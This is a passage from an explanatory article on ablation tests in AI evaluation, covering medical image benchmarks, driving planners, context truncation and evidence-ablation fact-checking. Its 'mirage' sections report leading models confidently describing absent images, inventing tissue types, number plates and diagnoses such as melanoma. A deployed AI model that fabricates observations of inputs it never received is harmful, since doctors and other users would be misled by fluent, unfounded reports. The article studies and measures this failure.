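| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

The small drops on JAMA do not necessarily indicate a shortcut. Three clinicians rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues and judged that most JAMA questions could be solved from the text. A doctor given the patient's history, symptoms and blood results might also reach the diagnosis without the picture. However, the small drops do mean that the JAMA score should not be used to measure how well a model reads images.

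For a stricter test, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. The text of these questions often amounts to little more than "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, guessing gives 20%. GPT-5 was right on 66.28% of the questions with the image and 37.71% without it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a raw retention of 57%, but part of that is guessing. Retention above chance is

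(37.71 − 20) / (66.28 − 20) = 0.38,

so GPT-5 kept 38% of the performance that guessing does not explain. By the same calculation, o3 kept 42%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36% and o4-mini 35%. Luck is not a plausible explanation. A model that guessed on 175 questions would score within about 6 points of 20% in 19 cases out of 20.

GPT-4o scored 46.3% with the images and 3.4% without them (six correct answers out of 175), which is far worse than guessing. It usually refused to answer when the image was missing, and the scoring counted refusals as errors. Its retention above chance comes out at −63%, which is meaningless because the formula assumes that the model answers every question. In a clinic, refusing to diagnose when the scan is missing is correct, but a ranking by text-only accuracy would put GPT-4o last. Experimenters who withhold an input should report refusals separately.

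### How the answer options gave the answers away

GPT-5 must have used something other than the image to find the right answers. Gu and colleagues looked for it by replacing the wrong options with options from other questions in the collection. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy as they replaced more of the wrong options.

| Distractors replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image withheld | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
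| Image supplied | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

Replacing the distractors with options unrelated to the image made the questions easier when the image was shown, as expected, but accuracy without the image fell to exactly chance. If the wording of the question had contained the clue, unrelated distractors should have made the right answer stand out more, so the clue must have been in the original combination of options. There are at least two possible explanations. Examiners choose distractors that resemble the right answer, so the option with the most in common with the others is often correct. Alternatively, GPT-5's training data may have included the question from the web, and the model may have recognised it by its list of options. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and neither clue would be available with a real patient, because there would be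 no list of options.

Two variations gave weaker results. Shuffling the order of the options lowered GPT-5's text-only accuracy by 5.7 points, which Gu and colleagues attribute to learned answer positions. But that is a net change of only ten questions, and the same shuffle raised its accuracy with images by eight questions, so the drop is weak evidence for their explanation. In the other variation, they replaced one distractor with "Unknown", which gave the models a way to decline. Text-only accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini but fell by 3 for o3. The models that gained were apparently eliminating "Unknown" as a wrong answer.

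Gu and colleagues also tested a counterfactual input. In 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that matched a distractor, so that the distractor became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow associations between images and answers. The figures also show that the images mattered a great deal. GPT-5 was originally wrong in 16.7% of cases, so if it had ignored the images, it would have scored at most 16.7% after the swap. The new image therefore led it to the new answer in at least 35% of cases. The remaining errors could mean that the model stuck to the answer the text suggested or, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, that the new images were harder to read. Counting how many of the wrong answers matched the old image would help to distinguish these explanations.

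Later results on new questions also suggest that models use medical images. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training, held after the models' release. The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly. The odds of a right answer on image questions were 0.33 times the odds on text-only questions when the models received the image, and 0.11 times when they did not. For a model that is right on 95% of the text-only questions, those ratios correspond to about 86% and 68% of the image questions. The images helped, but such a model could keep most of its right answers without them, even though the exam could not have been in its training data.

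Many medical evaluations still omit input ablation. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* scored models on 298 radiology questions without it, and lists this as a limitation because the study could not isolate what the images contributed.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

A multiple-choice score does not show what a model does when the image is missing. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 open-ended questions about images without attaching any images. They call it a mirage when a model describes the absent image with no sign of doubt. Every model did this more than 60% of the time, averaged over 20 categories of question. For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100%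 when the researchers added an ordinary instruction telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence.

The models invented specific details. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd and read out a Texas number plate. In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It often answered "normal", but more often it named a disease, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt in this experiment falsely stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which presumably encouraged the model to give one.

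Images can also go missing in real use, because uploads fail and software that passes a case from one program to another can drop an attachment. A doctor would then get a fluent report on a scan the model never received. The rates above come from the programming interfaces that developers use. In the companies' consumer apps, the models flagged the missing image more often, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment brought the mirages back at similar rates.

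### The mirage score and chance

To measure how much a benchmark result depends on images, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Each of the four models averaged between 70% and 80% across the six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

The mirage score is the same as raw retention, so it does not correct for chance. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If yes and no were equally common, a model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, although it retained nothing. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore partly due to its format, and it is unfair to compare scores between benchmarks with two, four and five options.

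Asadi and colleagues also give enough figures to make the correction for two benchmarks with five options, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions).

| Model and benchmark | With images | Without | Mirage score | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MicroVQA | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
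| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

After the correction, the main finding still holds for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept more than half of their above-chance performance without images. Gemini 3 Pro's results are quite different. It had the best scores with images and the worst without them. Its scores also conflict with a central claim of *Mirage*, that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy the images added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% without images, and they added 39.9 points.

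### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions without the X-rays. On ReXVQA's private test set, the model outscored every leading multimodal model and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took the result as a sign that "something is deeply wrong".

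The test is certainly flawed, because a model can use the wording of the questions and options alone to outscore radiologists who look at the X-rays. No ReXVQA score can therefore show by itself that a system reads X-rays. The result is weaker evidence about the large models. The small model had 100,000 examples to learn patterns in the wording from, and the radiologists had no such training. A large model without that training may not exploit the same patterns.

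### Telling the model that the image is missing

Benchmark designers have long looked for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess the answer without it. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image silently. They gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, either with the usual prompt or with added text saying that the image was missing and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the added text on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in 5. If the added text made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

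We can be fairly confident that a filter that relies on guessing misses some of the questions a model can answer without the image, but the reason is less certain. Asadi and colleagues infer that models have two modes, a cautious one for acknowledged guessing and another that uses hidden patterns while behaving as if the image were there. But the added sentences change the prompt in several ways at once, and a request to guess might lead a model to reason less carefully. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which is consistent with the idea of hidden patterns, because the same thing would happen if the model had learned the patterns in particular benchmarks, or their questions, during training.

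In *Mirage Probes*, a follow-up study of smaller models, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that mirages have two sources. A model may answer from the statistics of the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that does not exist and answer from that. They paraphrased each question four times and looked for sets in which one wording produced a mirage and another led the model to admit that the image was missing. Then they trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of wording using the models' internal activity while the real image was present. Probes that compared both wordings in a pair were right 96% to 97% of the time on VQA-RAD, where the text offers little help, and 71% to 76% on MedXpertQA-MM, where it offers more. If there are two sources, rewriting questions to remove textual clues would address only one of them.

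Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two sources as a hypothesis, and their labeling method is a reason for caution. They counted an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. An answer would also get this label if the model used the image but reached the conclusion the text already suggested.

### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Each model first takes the whole test without images. The experimenter then deletes every question that any model got right without images, and compares the models on the remaining questions with images. The procedure removed about three quarters of each benchmark when applied to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, leaving 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

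Those proportions don't by themselves show how many questions are defective, because a lucky guess is enough to delete a question. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and with four options the figure is 58%. About half of each benchmark would therefore be deleted even if the text contained no information about the answers.

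Accuracy on the surviving questions is also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, the three models' scores fell from between 61% and 69% to between 15% and 23%, close to the chance score of 20%. The lower scores are still some evidence that the images changed the answers, because B-Clean removes every question that any of the models answers correctly without the image. A model that ignored the images and always gave the same answer to a given question would therefore score zero. Asadi and colleagues warn that the scores are relative to the set of models and should not be read as absolute.

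The procedure is more useful for comparing models, though the headline result is again fragile. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning, but by margins of only 2.0 and 1.1 points. With so few questions, the standard error of such a difference is around 3 points. The change on MMMU-Pro is more substantial, because GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on the full test and lost that lead after cleaning.

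### Why training permits mirages

An account from October 2026 traces mirages to the way developers train these models. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, start from the standard objective, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer A when it has the question Q and the image V. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The difference between their average losses is

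H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. For a yes-or-no question whose wording gives no hint, an image that settles the answer adds 1 bit. If the wording already makes one answer 90% likely, the same image adds 0.47 bits, and at 99% it adds 0.08. A model therefore loses less by ignoring the images when the answers are easier to predict from the training questions alone.

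This argument depends on the data. The objective still rewards using the image whenever it adds information, and across the ten kinds of material that Ahmed and colleagues tested, from chest X-rays to documents, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points. A more general argument is that training examples almost always include the right image, so the objective doesn't constrain what the model does when the image is missing or belongs to another question. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves as if it had the most likely image for that question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the invented scans so often contain disease.

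Their remedy follows from this second argument. They trained models on each question four times: with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of another kind. The correct response in the last three cases was to decline. Over 15 training runs on ten base models, the share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The models also learned to decline some valid images, rejecting 3.5–25% of them in four runs of one model.

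The method has an earlier training stage meant to remove the benefit of ignoring the image. When Ahmed and colleagues trained with only the version of this stage that the mathematics covers, mirages stayed near their original level. Most of the reduction came from training on examples of missing and mismatched images, so a gap in the training data looks like the better-supported explanation.

### Driving without cameras

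In self-driving research, the same kind of test can be followed by a second one in which the planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, is allowed to steer. Many researchers evaluated planners on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The planner receives the data up to some moment and predicts the path for the next three seconds. Its error is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. This evaluation is called open-loop because the planner's predictions don't affect where the recorded car goes.

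In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera or laser data. Its inputs were the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The average error of its planned paths was about 20% lower than that of planners with a full set of sensors, although those planners' paths collided less often with recorded objects.

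Motion is a good predictor for two reasons. First, nearly three quarters of the nuScenes data is straight driving, according to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024). A car doing 10 metres per second on a straight road will usually be about 30 metres further on in three seconds, whatever the camera shows. Second, a human was driving. If the car has begun to slow down, the driver has probably seen a red light, and the speed reading reflects what the driver saw. A planner can then score well by copying the slowing, without detecting the light itself.

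The network without cameras shows only that the car's motion is sufficient. To test what the full planners used, Li and colleagues took planners that received both camera images and the car's speed, and blanked the images without retraining. The planned paths changed little, whereas false speed readings disrupted them badly. These planners had therefore learned to rely on the car's motion even though they had cameras.

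In real use, no human is braking for the red light, so the car's speed no longer carries that information and reflects only the planner's own earlier decisions. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, measured the consequence on another collection, nuPlan, which includes a simulator. One of their planners had only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its lane, with no information about other vehicles. It scored 86 out of 100 at predicting the human's path (the open-loop score) and about 50 when it steered the simulated car. An old rule that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead predicted less well, scoring 38, but steered better, scoring about 76.

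The cameraless network of Zhai and colleagues did worse still. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a version of it for *Bench2Drive*, a simulated test of 220 short routes with hazards such as cars cutting in, and it completed none of them successfully. Planners with cameras completed some routes but failed most of their attempts. Part of the difference came from the more varied traffic, since the cameraless version also predicted recorded paths from this simulator much less accurately than its rivals did. The nuPlan comparison is cleaner because both scores come from the same collection of traffic scenarios.

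### When removing an input improves driving

Removing a misleading input before training can make a planner drive better. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A program trained to imitate the driver from images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the program drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes. A program trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in the road instead, and it drives far better even though it predicts the recorded driving slightly less well.

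The same thing had happened to real planners. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program that saw the car's recent history predicted held-out human actions better than one that didn't, but collided more often and needed more interventions when it drove in simulation. They reproduced the effect in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. Programs trained to imitate expert play from these screens scored worse than programs trained on the plain screen, even though they had strictly more information.

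An engineer can't always know in advance which input to cover. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network on many random subsets of the inputs, masking the rest. They then chose among the subsets either by running the network on the task or by asking an expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. More recordings of the same kind would not have settled the choice, because the brake light predicts braking in all of them.

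A laboratory ablation can therefore be misleading about which inputs a program should rely on once deployed. In the dashboard example, covering the light raises the prediction error, which would usually be taken to mean that the light is a valuable input. The light does help predict recordings of a human driver, but the program that can do without it is the better one to put on the road.

### What a failed partial-input test leaves open

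A low score on a partial-input test does not rule out a shortcut, although a high score is strong evidence of one. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that a shortcut can be spread over two inputs so that testing either one alone does not reveal it.

Suppose that half of the X-rays in a collection have a white border, and half of the questions contain the word "scan" where the others have "image". The answer is "yes" when an X-ray with a border comes with "scan" or one without a border comes with "image", and "no" otherwise. A model given only the questions or only the X-rays scores 50%. A model given both can score 100% without any medical knowledge. Feng and colleagues built artificial datasets with patterns like this, then looked for similar patterns that occur naturally in SNLI. Some SNLI sentence pairs were considered hard because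 classifiers that read only the hypothesis got them wrong. When Feng and colleagues added trivial patterns from the premise to such a classifier, it solved 15% of those pairs.

A more common problem is a shortcut that lies entirely within the withheld input. The hypothetical skin classifier that relied on pen marks would fall to chance without the photographs, just as a sound classifier would. It would also pass B-Clean, because all its right answers depend on the image. Withholding a whole image can show that a model doesn't need it, but experimenters have to remove or alter parts separately to find out which ones the model relies on.

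## Removing information step by step

Withholding a whole image or camera yields one score to compare with the score with the full input. An experimenter can learn more by removing an input in stages and measuring performance after each stage. The scores form a removal curve, which shows roughly where the necessary information is and how much performance remains when little of the input is left.

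### Building the series

An experimenter has to decide what to remove first, how much to remove at each step, and when to stop. The results are easiest to interpret when the series is nested, meaning that each stage keeps only material that was also in the previous stage. Any change in the score must then come from the latest removal or from whatever replaced the removed part. If a stage also restores something, the change in the score combines the effects of the removal and the restoration.

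The order of removal can determine the shape of the curve. BABILong, one of the benchmarks used in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026), scatters simple facts such as "Mary went to the kitchen" through long passages of book text and asks a question about them. Arjmandi shortened the same prompts in two ways, either cutting text from the middle, whatever it contained, or cutting only book text and keeping every fact. The table shows the share of right answers as the prompts shrank.

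| Model and rule | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, middle cut | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5, only book text cut | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, middle cut | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, only book text cut | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.5 performs worse as prompts are cut from the middle, but not when only book text is cut. When cuts from the middle had reduced prompts to a quarter of their length, the facts needed for the answer survived in fewer than 1% of cases, so the decline mostly reflects how quickly the cuts delete the answer. The comparison is flawed because a quarter of the prompts contained no book text. Cutting only book text could not shorten those prompts, which helps keep the curve for that method flat.

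Removing a lot at each step requires fewer runs but leaves it unclear which part of the removed material mattered. Smaller steps show more precisely where the score drops, but the differences between steps are also smaller and harder to distinguish from noise. Where possible, the series should continue until no input is left, so that the last score can be used to check the chance score.

### How far back language models read

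Language models predict each word from the words before it, so a natural series shortens the preceding text. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, did this to LSTMs, a type of network that was common before today's transformers. They kept only the most recent tokens (words or parts of words), from 5 up to 1,000 of them, and measured perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability of the correct next word ).

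A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Khandelwal and colleagues defined the effective context as the length at which perplexity comes within 1–2% of its value with unlimited text. Perplexity came within 1% of that value at about 150 tokens for newspaper articles and 250 for Wikipedia, so they put the effective context at about 200 tokens.

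This figure is an average over words that need very different amounts of context. The models used only the last 10 tokens to predict a word like "the", but needed more than 200 for rare words. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found a similar pattern in later models, where disturbing up to 6,000 tokens of earlier text had little effect on common words but made rare ones harder to predict. An average curve can therefore be flat even though some predictions depend on the removed text.

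Khandelwal and colleagues also found that shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back did not affect the models' performance, but replacing the same text with random words made it worse. The models used which words appeared there, but not their order. They were not retrained on altered text, so the measured drops in performance are upper bounds on how much the missing information helped.

More recent models use text from much further back. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.2 on questions about long documents when it received up to 128,000 tokens, and 16.0 when the experimenters cut the middle until 16,000 were left. The model must have used something in the middle, but as Arjmandi's results show, the size of such a drop also depends on how often the cuts happen to delete the answer.

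### Plateaus, cliffs and rises

A plateau at the start of a curve means that the model doesn't need the removed material as long as it has the rest. If the inputs overlap, removing them in a different order would move the plateau. A plateau at the end, above the chance score, suggests that the model can still use some other source, such as a clue in the remaining text or knowledge retained from training.

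A sudden drop in the score, or cliff, suggests that the last usable copy of some necessary information has been removed. It can also mean that the altered input has become too different from the model's training data, as with the photographs that lost 90% of their pixels. In that case, retraining on the altered inputs should restore much of the score.

Deciding where a plateau ends requires a threshold. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of language models on compressed text, uses the first level of compression at which accuracy is at least five percentage points below the baseline. If the test has too few questions, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

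Removing information can also raise scores. In *SOP-Maze*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models long business procedures, then simplified them in three stages. One task was to work out from timestamps how long a customer service agent had taken to reply. On the original task, Claude Opus 4 was right 40% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6 was right 30% of the time. Both gained more than 20 points when they were asked only for the reply time, with the whole procedure still in the prompt. When they were asked directly, without the procedure, both models and a third reached 90%.

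Wang and colleagues infer that the models can do the arithmetic but that the complicated context makes it harder for them. That is probably part of the explanation, but the first gain came from dropping the question's other requirements, which left fewer ways to fail, before they removed any of the procedure. In another task, which depended on noticing sarcasm, accuracy improved only slightly and levelled off at around 70%, so extra information was not the main difficulty there. The benchmark averages only 17 cases per task, so all these percentages are rough.

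If accuracy rises as information is removed, laboratory tests that use tidy prompts may overestimate accuracy in deployment. A developer who tested only the direct question would expect 90% accuracy, but an employee who pasted in the whole procedure might get 40%.

### Covering a skin lesion in stages

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed medical information from photographs of skin lesions in an order that followed doctors' diagnostic rules. They first blacked out the lesion, which left its outline. Then they covered the outline with a black box, and finally they enlarged the box to hide the lesion's size, covering about 70% of most images. They trained new networks at every stage to tell melanomas from harmless lesions.

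A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated the series in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* with one change. They replaced everything around the lesion with the average of all the training images, so every picture had the same background. The table gives the AUCs from both studies for ISIC, a large public archive.

| Background | Lesion visible | Lesion blacked out | Box over lesion | Larger box |
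|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.863 | 0.773 | 0.771 | 0.711 |
| Average image | 0.815 | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.598 |

With the original background, the networks kept (0.711 − 0.5) / (0.863 − 0.5) = 58% of their above-chance performance after losing every feature that doctors use. Black images gave an AUC of 0.50, so the networks must have been using what remained of the pictures. Bissoto and colleagues point out that 0.711 is higher than the average of 0.67 for 157 dermatologists, but the dermatologists judged a different selection of images and had no chance to learn the archive's quirks.

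The original curve has a plateau where the box covers the outline, with AUCs of 0.773 and 0.771. With a uniform background, the same step lowered the AUC by 0.057. The outline therefore contained useful information, and something in the original background had made up for its loss.

The last figure, 0.598, is still above chance, although both the lesion and its surroundings are gone. These images should differ in little except the position and size of the box. Very large lesions still required a larger box, so the box itself probably provided some information about the answer.

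To find out what background information the networks used, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand, including rulers, ink marks, hair and dark corners. None was more than modestly correlated with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined many weak cues, but Bissoto and colleagues think the networks probably detected differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for people to see.

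Networks trained on the ISIC images with the larger box reached an AUC of 0.715 on a second collection, a teaching resource called the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*. The cue, whatever it was, worked there too, so a test on another collection would not necessarily have exposed the shortcut. If the cue was the equipment, it would disappear in a clinic that photographs every patient with the same camera. However, because the networks were retrained on the altered images, the curves show only that the background was sufficient for these scores. A network trained on intact photographs might have relied on the lesion.

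### Classifying cancer trials without the results

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) addressed this ambiguity by adding counterfactual inputs to the removals. The study tested language models on 250 published cancer trials from seven major journals. The models had to decide whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to test. They received the title and abstract, the title alone, or only the DOI, a code that identifies a publication. The last two rows of the table come from the counterfactual inputs.

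| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Title and abstract, result reversed | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Same, with the original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Of the 250 trials, 146 had met their endpoint, so always answering "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time. GPT-5.2 retains (0.82 − 0.584) / (0.96 − 0.584) = 63% of its accuracy above this baseline with the title and (0.67 − 0.584) / (0.96 − 0.584) = 23% with the DOI. The figures are 79% and 12% for Gemini, and 53% and 12% for Claude. The series isn't quite nested, because the DOI was not in the original prompt.

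Few titles state the result, and Windisch had to change only 13 of them to reverse the trials' outcomes. A model that used the result in those 13 titles and answered "positive" for the rest would be right about 61% of the time, so the models that scored 79% to 88% must have used other clues. They may have picked up hints in the wording or memorized the trials.

All three models got some information from the DOI alone, even though the 95% confidence intervals for Gemini's and Claude's scores, which run from 0.57 to 0.69, include the baseline. This is clearer when accuracy is calculated separately for positive and negative trials and then averaged. A model that always answers "positive" would average 50%, because it would be right on all the positive trials and none of the negative ones. The three models averaged between 63% and 66%, with a standard error of about 3 points. They may have recognized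 the trial from its DOI, or they may have identified only the journal and year, which could help because prestigious journals publish somewhat more positive results. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials to find out.

The results so far are compatible with models that recognise a famous trial from its title, recall its outcome, and read the abstract only when they can't recall the outcome. Such models would do worse on trials published after their training.

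The counterfactual inputs rule this out as a general explanation. Windisch reversed the main result in each abstract, changing as little else as possible, and scored the models against the reversed result. Given only the title, GPT-5.2 had been right on 82% of trials, and 237 of the 250 titles were unchanged. If it had trusted the title or its memory over the abstract, it would have given the original result for most of those trials and scored badly. Instead it followed the edited abstract 99% of the time, and the other models did so 96% and 98% of the time.

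The models could therefore get many answers right from the title alone, but they hardly used it when they also had the abstract. As with the two hypothetical classifiers that had cues A and B, only a conflict between the cues could reveal this.

Most of the 96% accuracy should carry over to new trials, since they also come with abstracts. The main doubt is about unclear abstracts, because the experiment shows that models follow an explicit result, but they may rely on memory when the text is vague. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did better on the edited abstracts than on the real ones, which suggests that the edits stated the outcome more plainly than many authors do.

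Adding the original DOI to the edited abstracts created a conflict between the DOI and the text. Gemini then recognised 92% of the trials that the edits had made positive, down from 96% without the DOI. The difference is about four trials in a single run, so it is weak evidence that the DOI influenced the answers.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Instead of fixing the order of removal in advance, an experimenter can base it on the model's own citations. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, do this in a procedure called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. The model receives a claim and a set of sentences. It answers that the sentences support the claim, refute it or do not contain enough information, and it lists the sentences behind its verdict. The experimenter deletes those sentences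 and asks again:

S(r+1) = S(r) without E(r),

where S(r) is the set of sentences in round r and E(r) is what the model cited from it. Deng and colleagues stopped after four rounds of removal, when accuracy had levelled off.

The test used only claims that the full set of sentences supports or refutes. A model that relies strictly on the text should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is removed. Its accuracy, scored against the original verdict, should then fall to zero, so a steep drop is the desired result. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, a Llama model gave the same verdict after the supporting sentence was removed, and cited an irrelevant sentence.

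Let a₀ be the accuracy before any removal, a₁ the accuracy after one round, and a_R the accuracy after the last. The three measures are:

- immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀
- end-state retention = 1 − a_R / a₀
- ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + … + a_R) / R

Higher values are better for all three, which makes two of the names misleading. End-state retention is high when the model retains little accuracy, and ideal offset is high when the model is close to the ideal. Ideal offset is also a flawed way to compare models, because it doesn't adjust for initial accuracy. If two models never changed their answers, one that was right half the time would get 50%, while one that was right 96% of the time would get 4%.

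These are the results, in per cent, on FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia:

| Model | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
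| Llama, REAL training | 95.7 | 99.1 | 99.99 | 99.7 |

### Do the models rely more on memory than on evidence?

Deng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that off-the-shelf (untuned) models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence they receive. Three of the four lost more than half of their accuracy in the first round on all four collections, which are FEVER and three others covering science, climate and COVID-19. After four rounds on FEVER, Gemini was right on about 1% of claims and Qwen on about 4%. The conclusion fits Llama best, but Llama still lost two thirds of its accuracy by the end.

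The accuracy that remains after each deletion may come from evidence still in the text rather than from memory. The procedure deletes only what the model cites, and in the first round the untuned models found between 65% and 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence, so the rest stayed in the text for the next round. Documents also contain repeated information, and the annotators did not mark every sentence that would settle a claim. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this redundancy makes it hard to tell whether a model is using the evidence or recalling the answer.

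They also examined the models' internal activity for signs of stored knowledge. As they removed evidence, Llama's activity on three of the four collections became more like its activity when it received the claim alone. But removing sentences also makes the prompt itself more like the claim alone, so some of this shift is likely whether or not the model is recalling facts. The results may also not apply to current models, since GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and all four models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

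The ordinary fine-tuned model is a more serious problem. Its accuracy rose to 96.2%, but without the sentences it had cited, it was still right on about 86% of the claims. Someone who compared only initial accuracy would choose it over all the untuned models.

The model may have kept answering because it never saw a training example in which declining was correct. Deng and colleagues had excluded claims with too little evidence from their data. Its answers were usually right, whereas random guesses between "support" and "refute" would be right only about half the time, so it must have used stored knowledge, leftover evidence or patterns in the wording of the claims. A partial-input test with only the claims would show how accurate it was without any of the sentences.

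REAL, the remedy that Deng and colleagues propose, adds the missing examples. The model sees each claim c once with all the sentences S and once without the evidence E*, and training minimises

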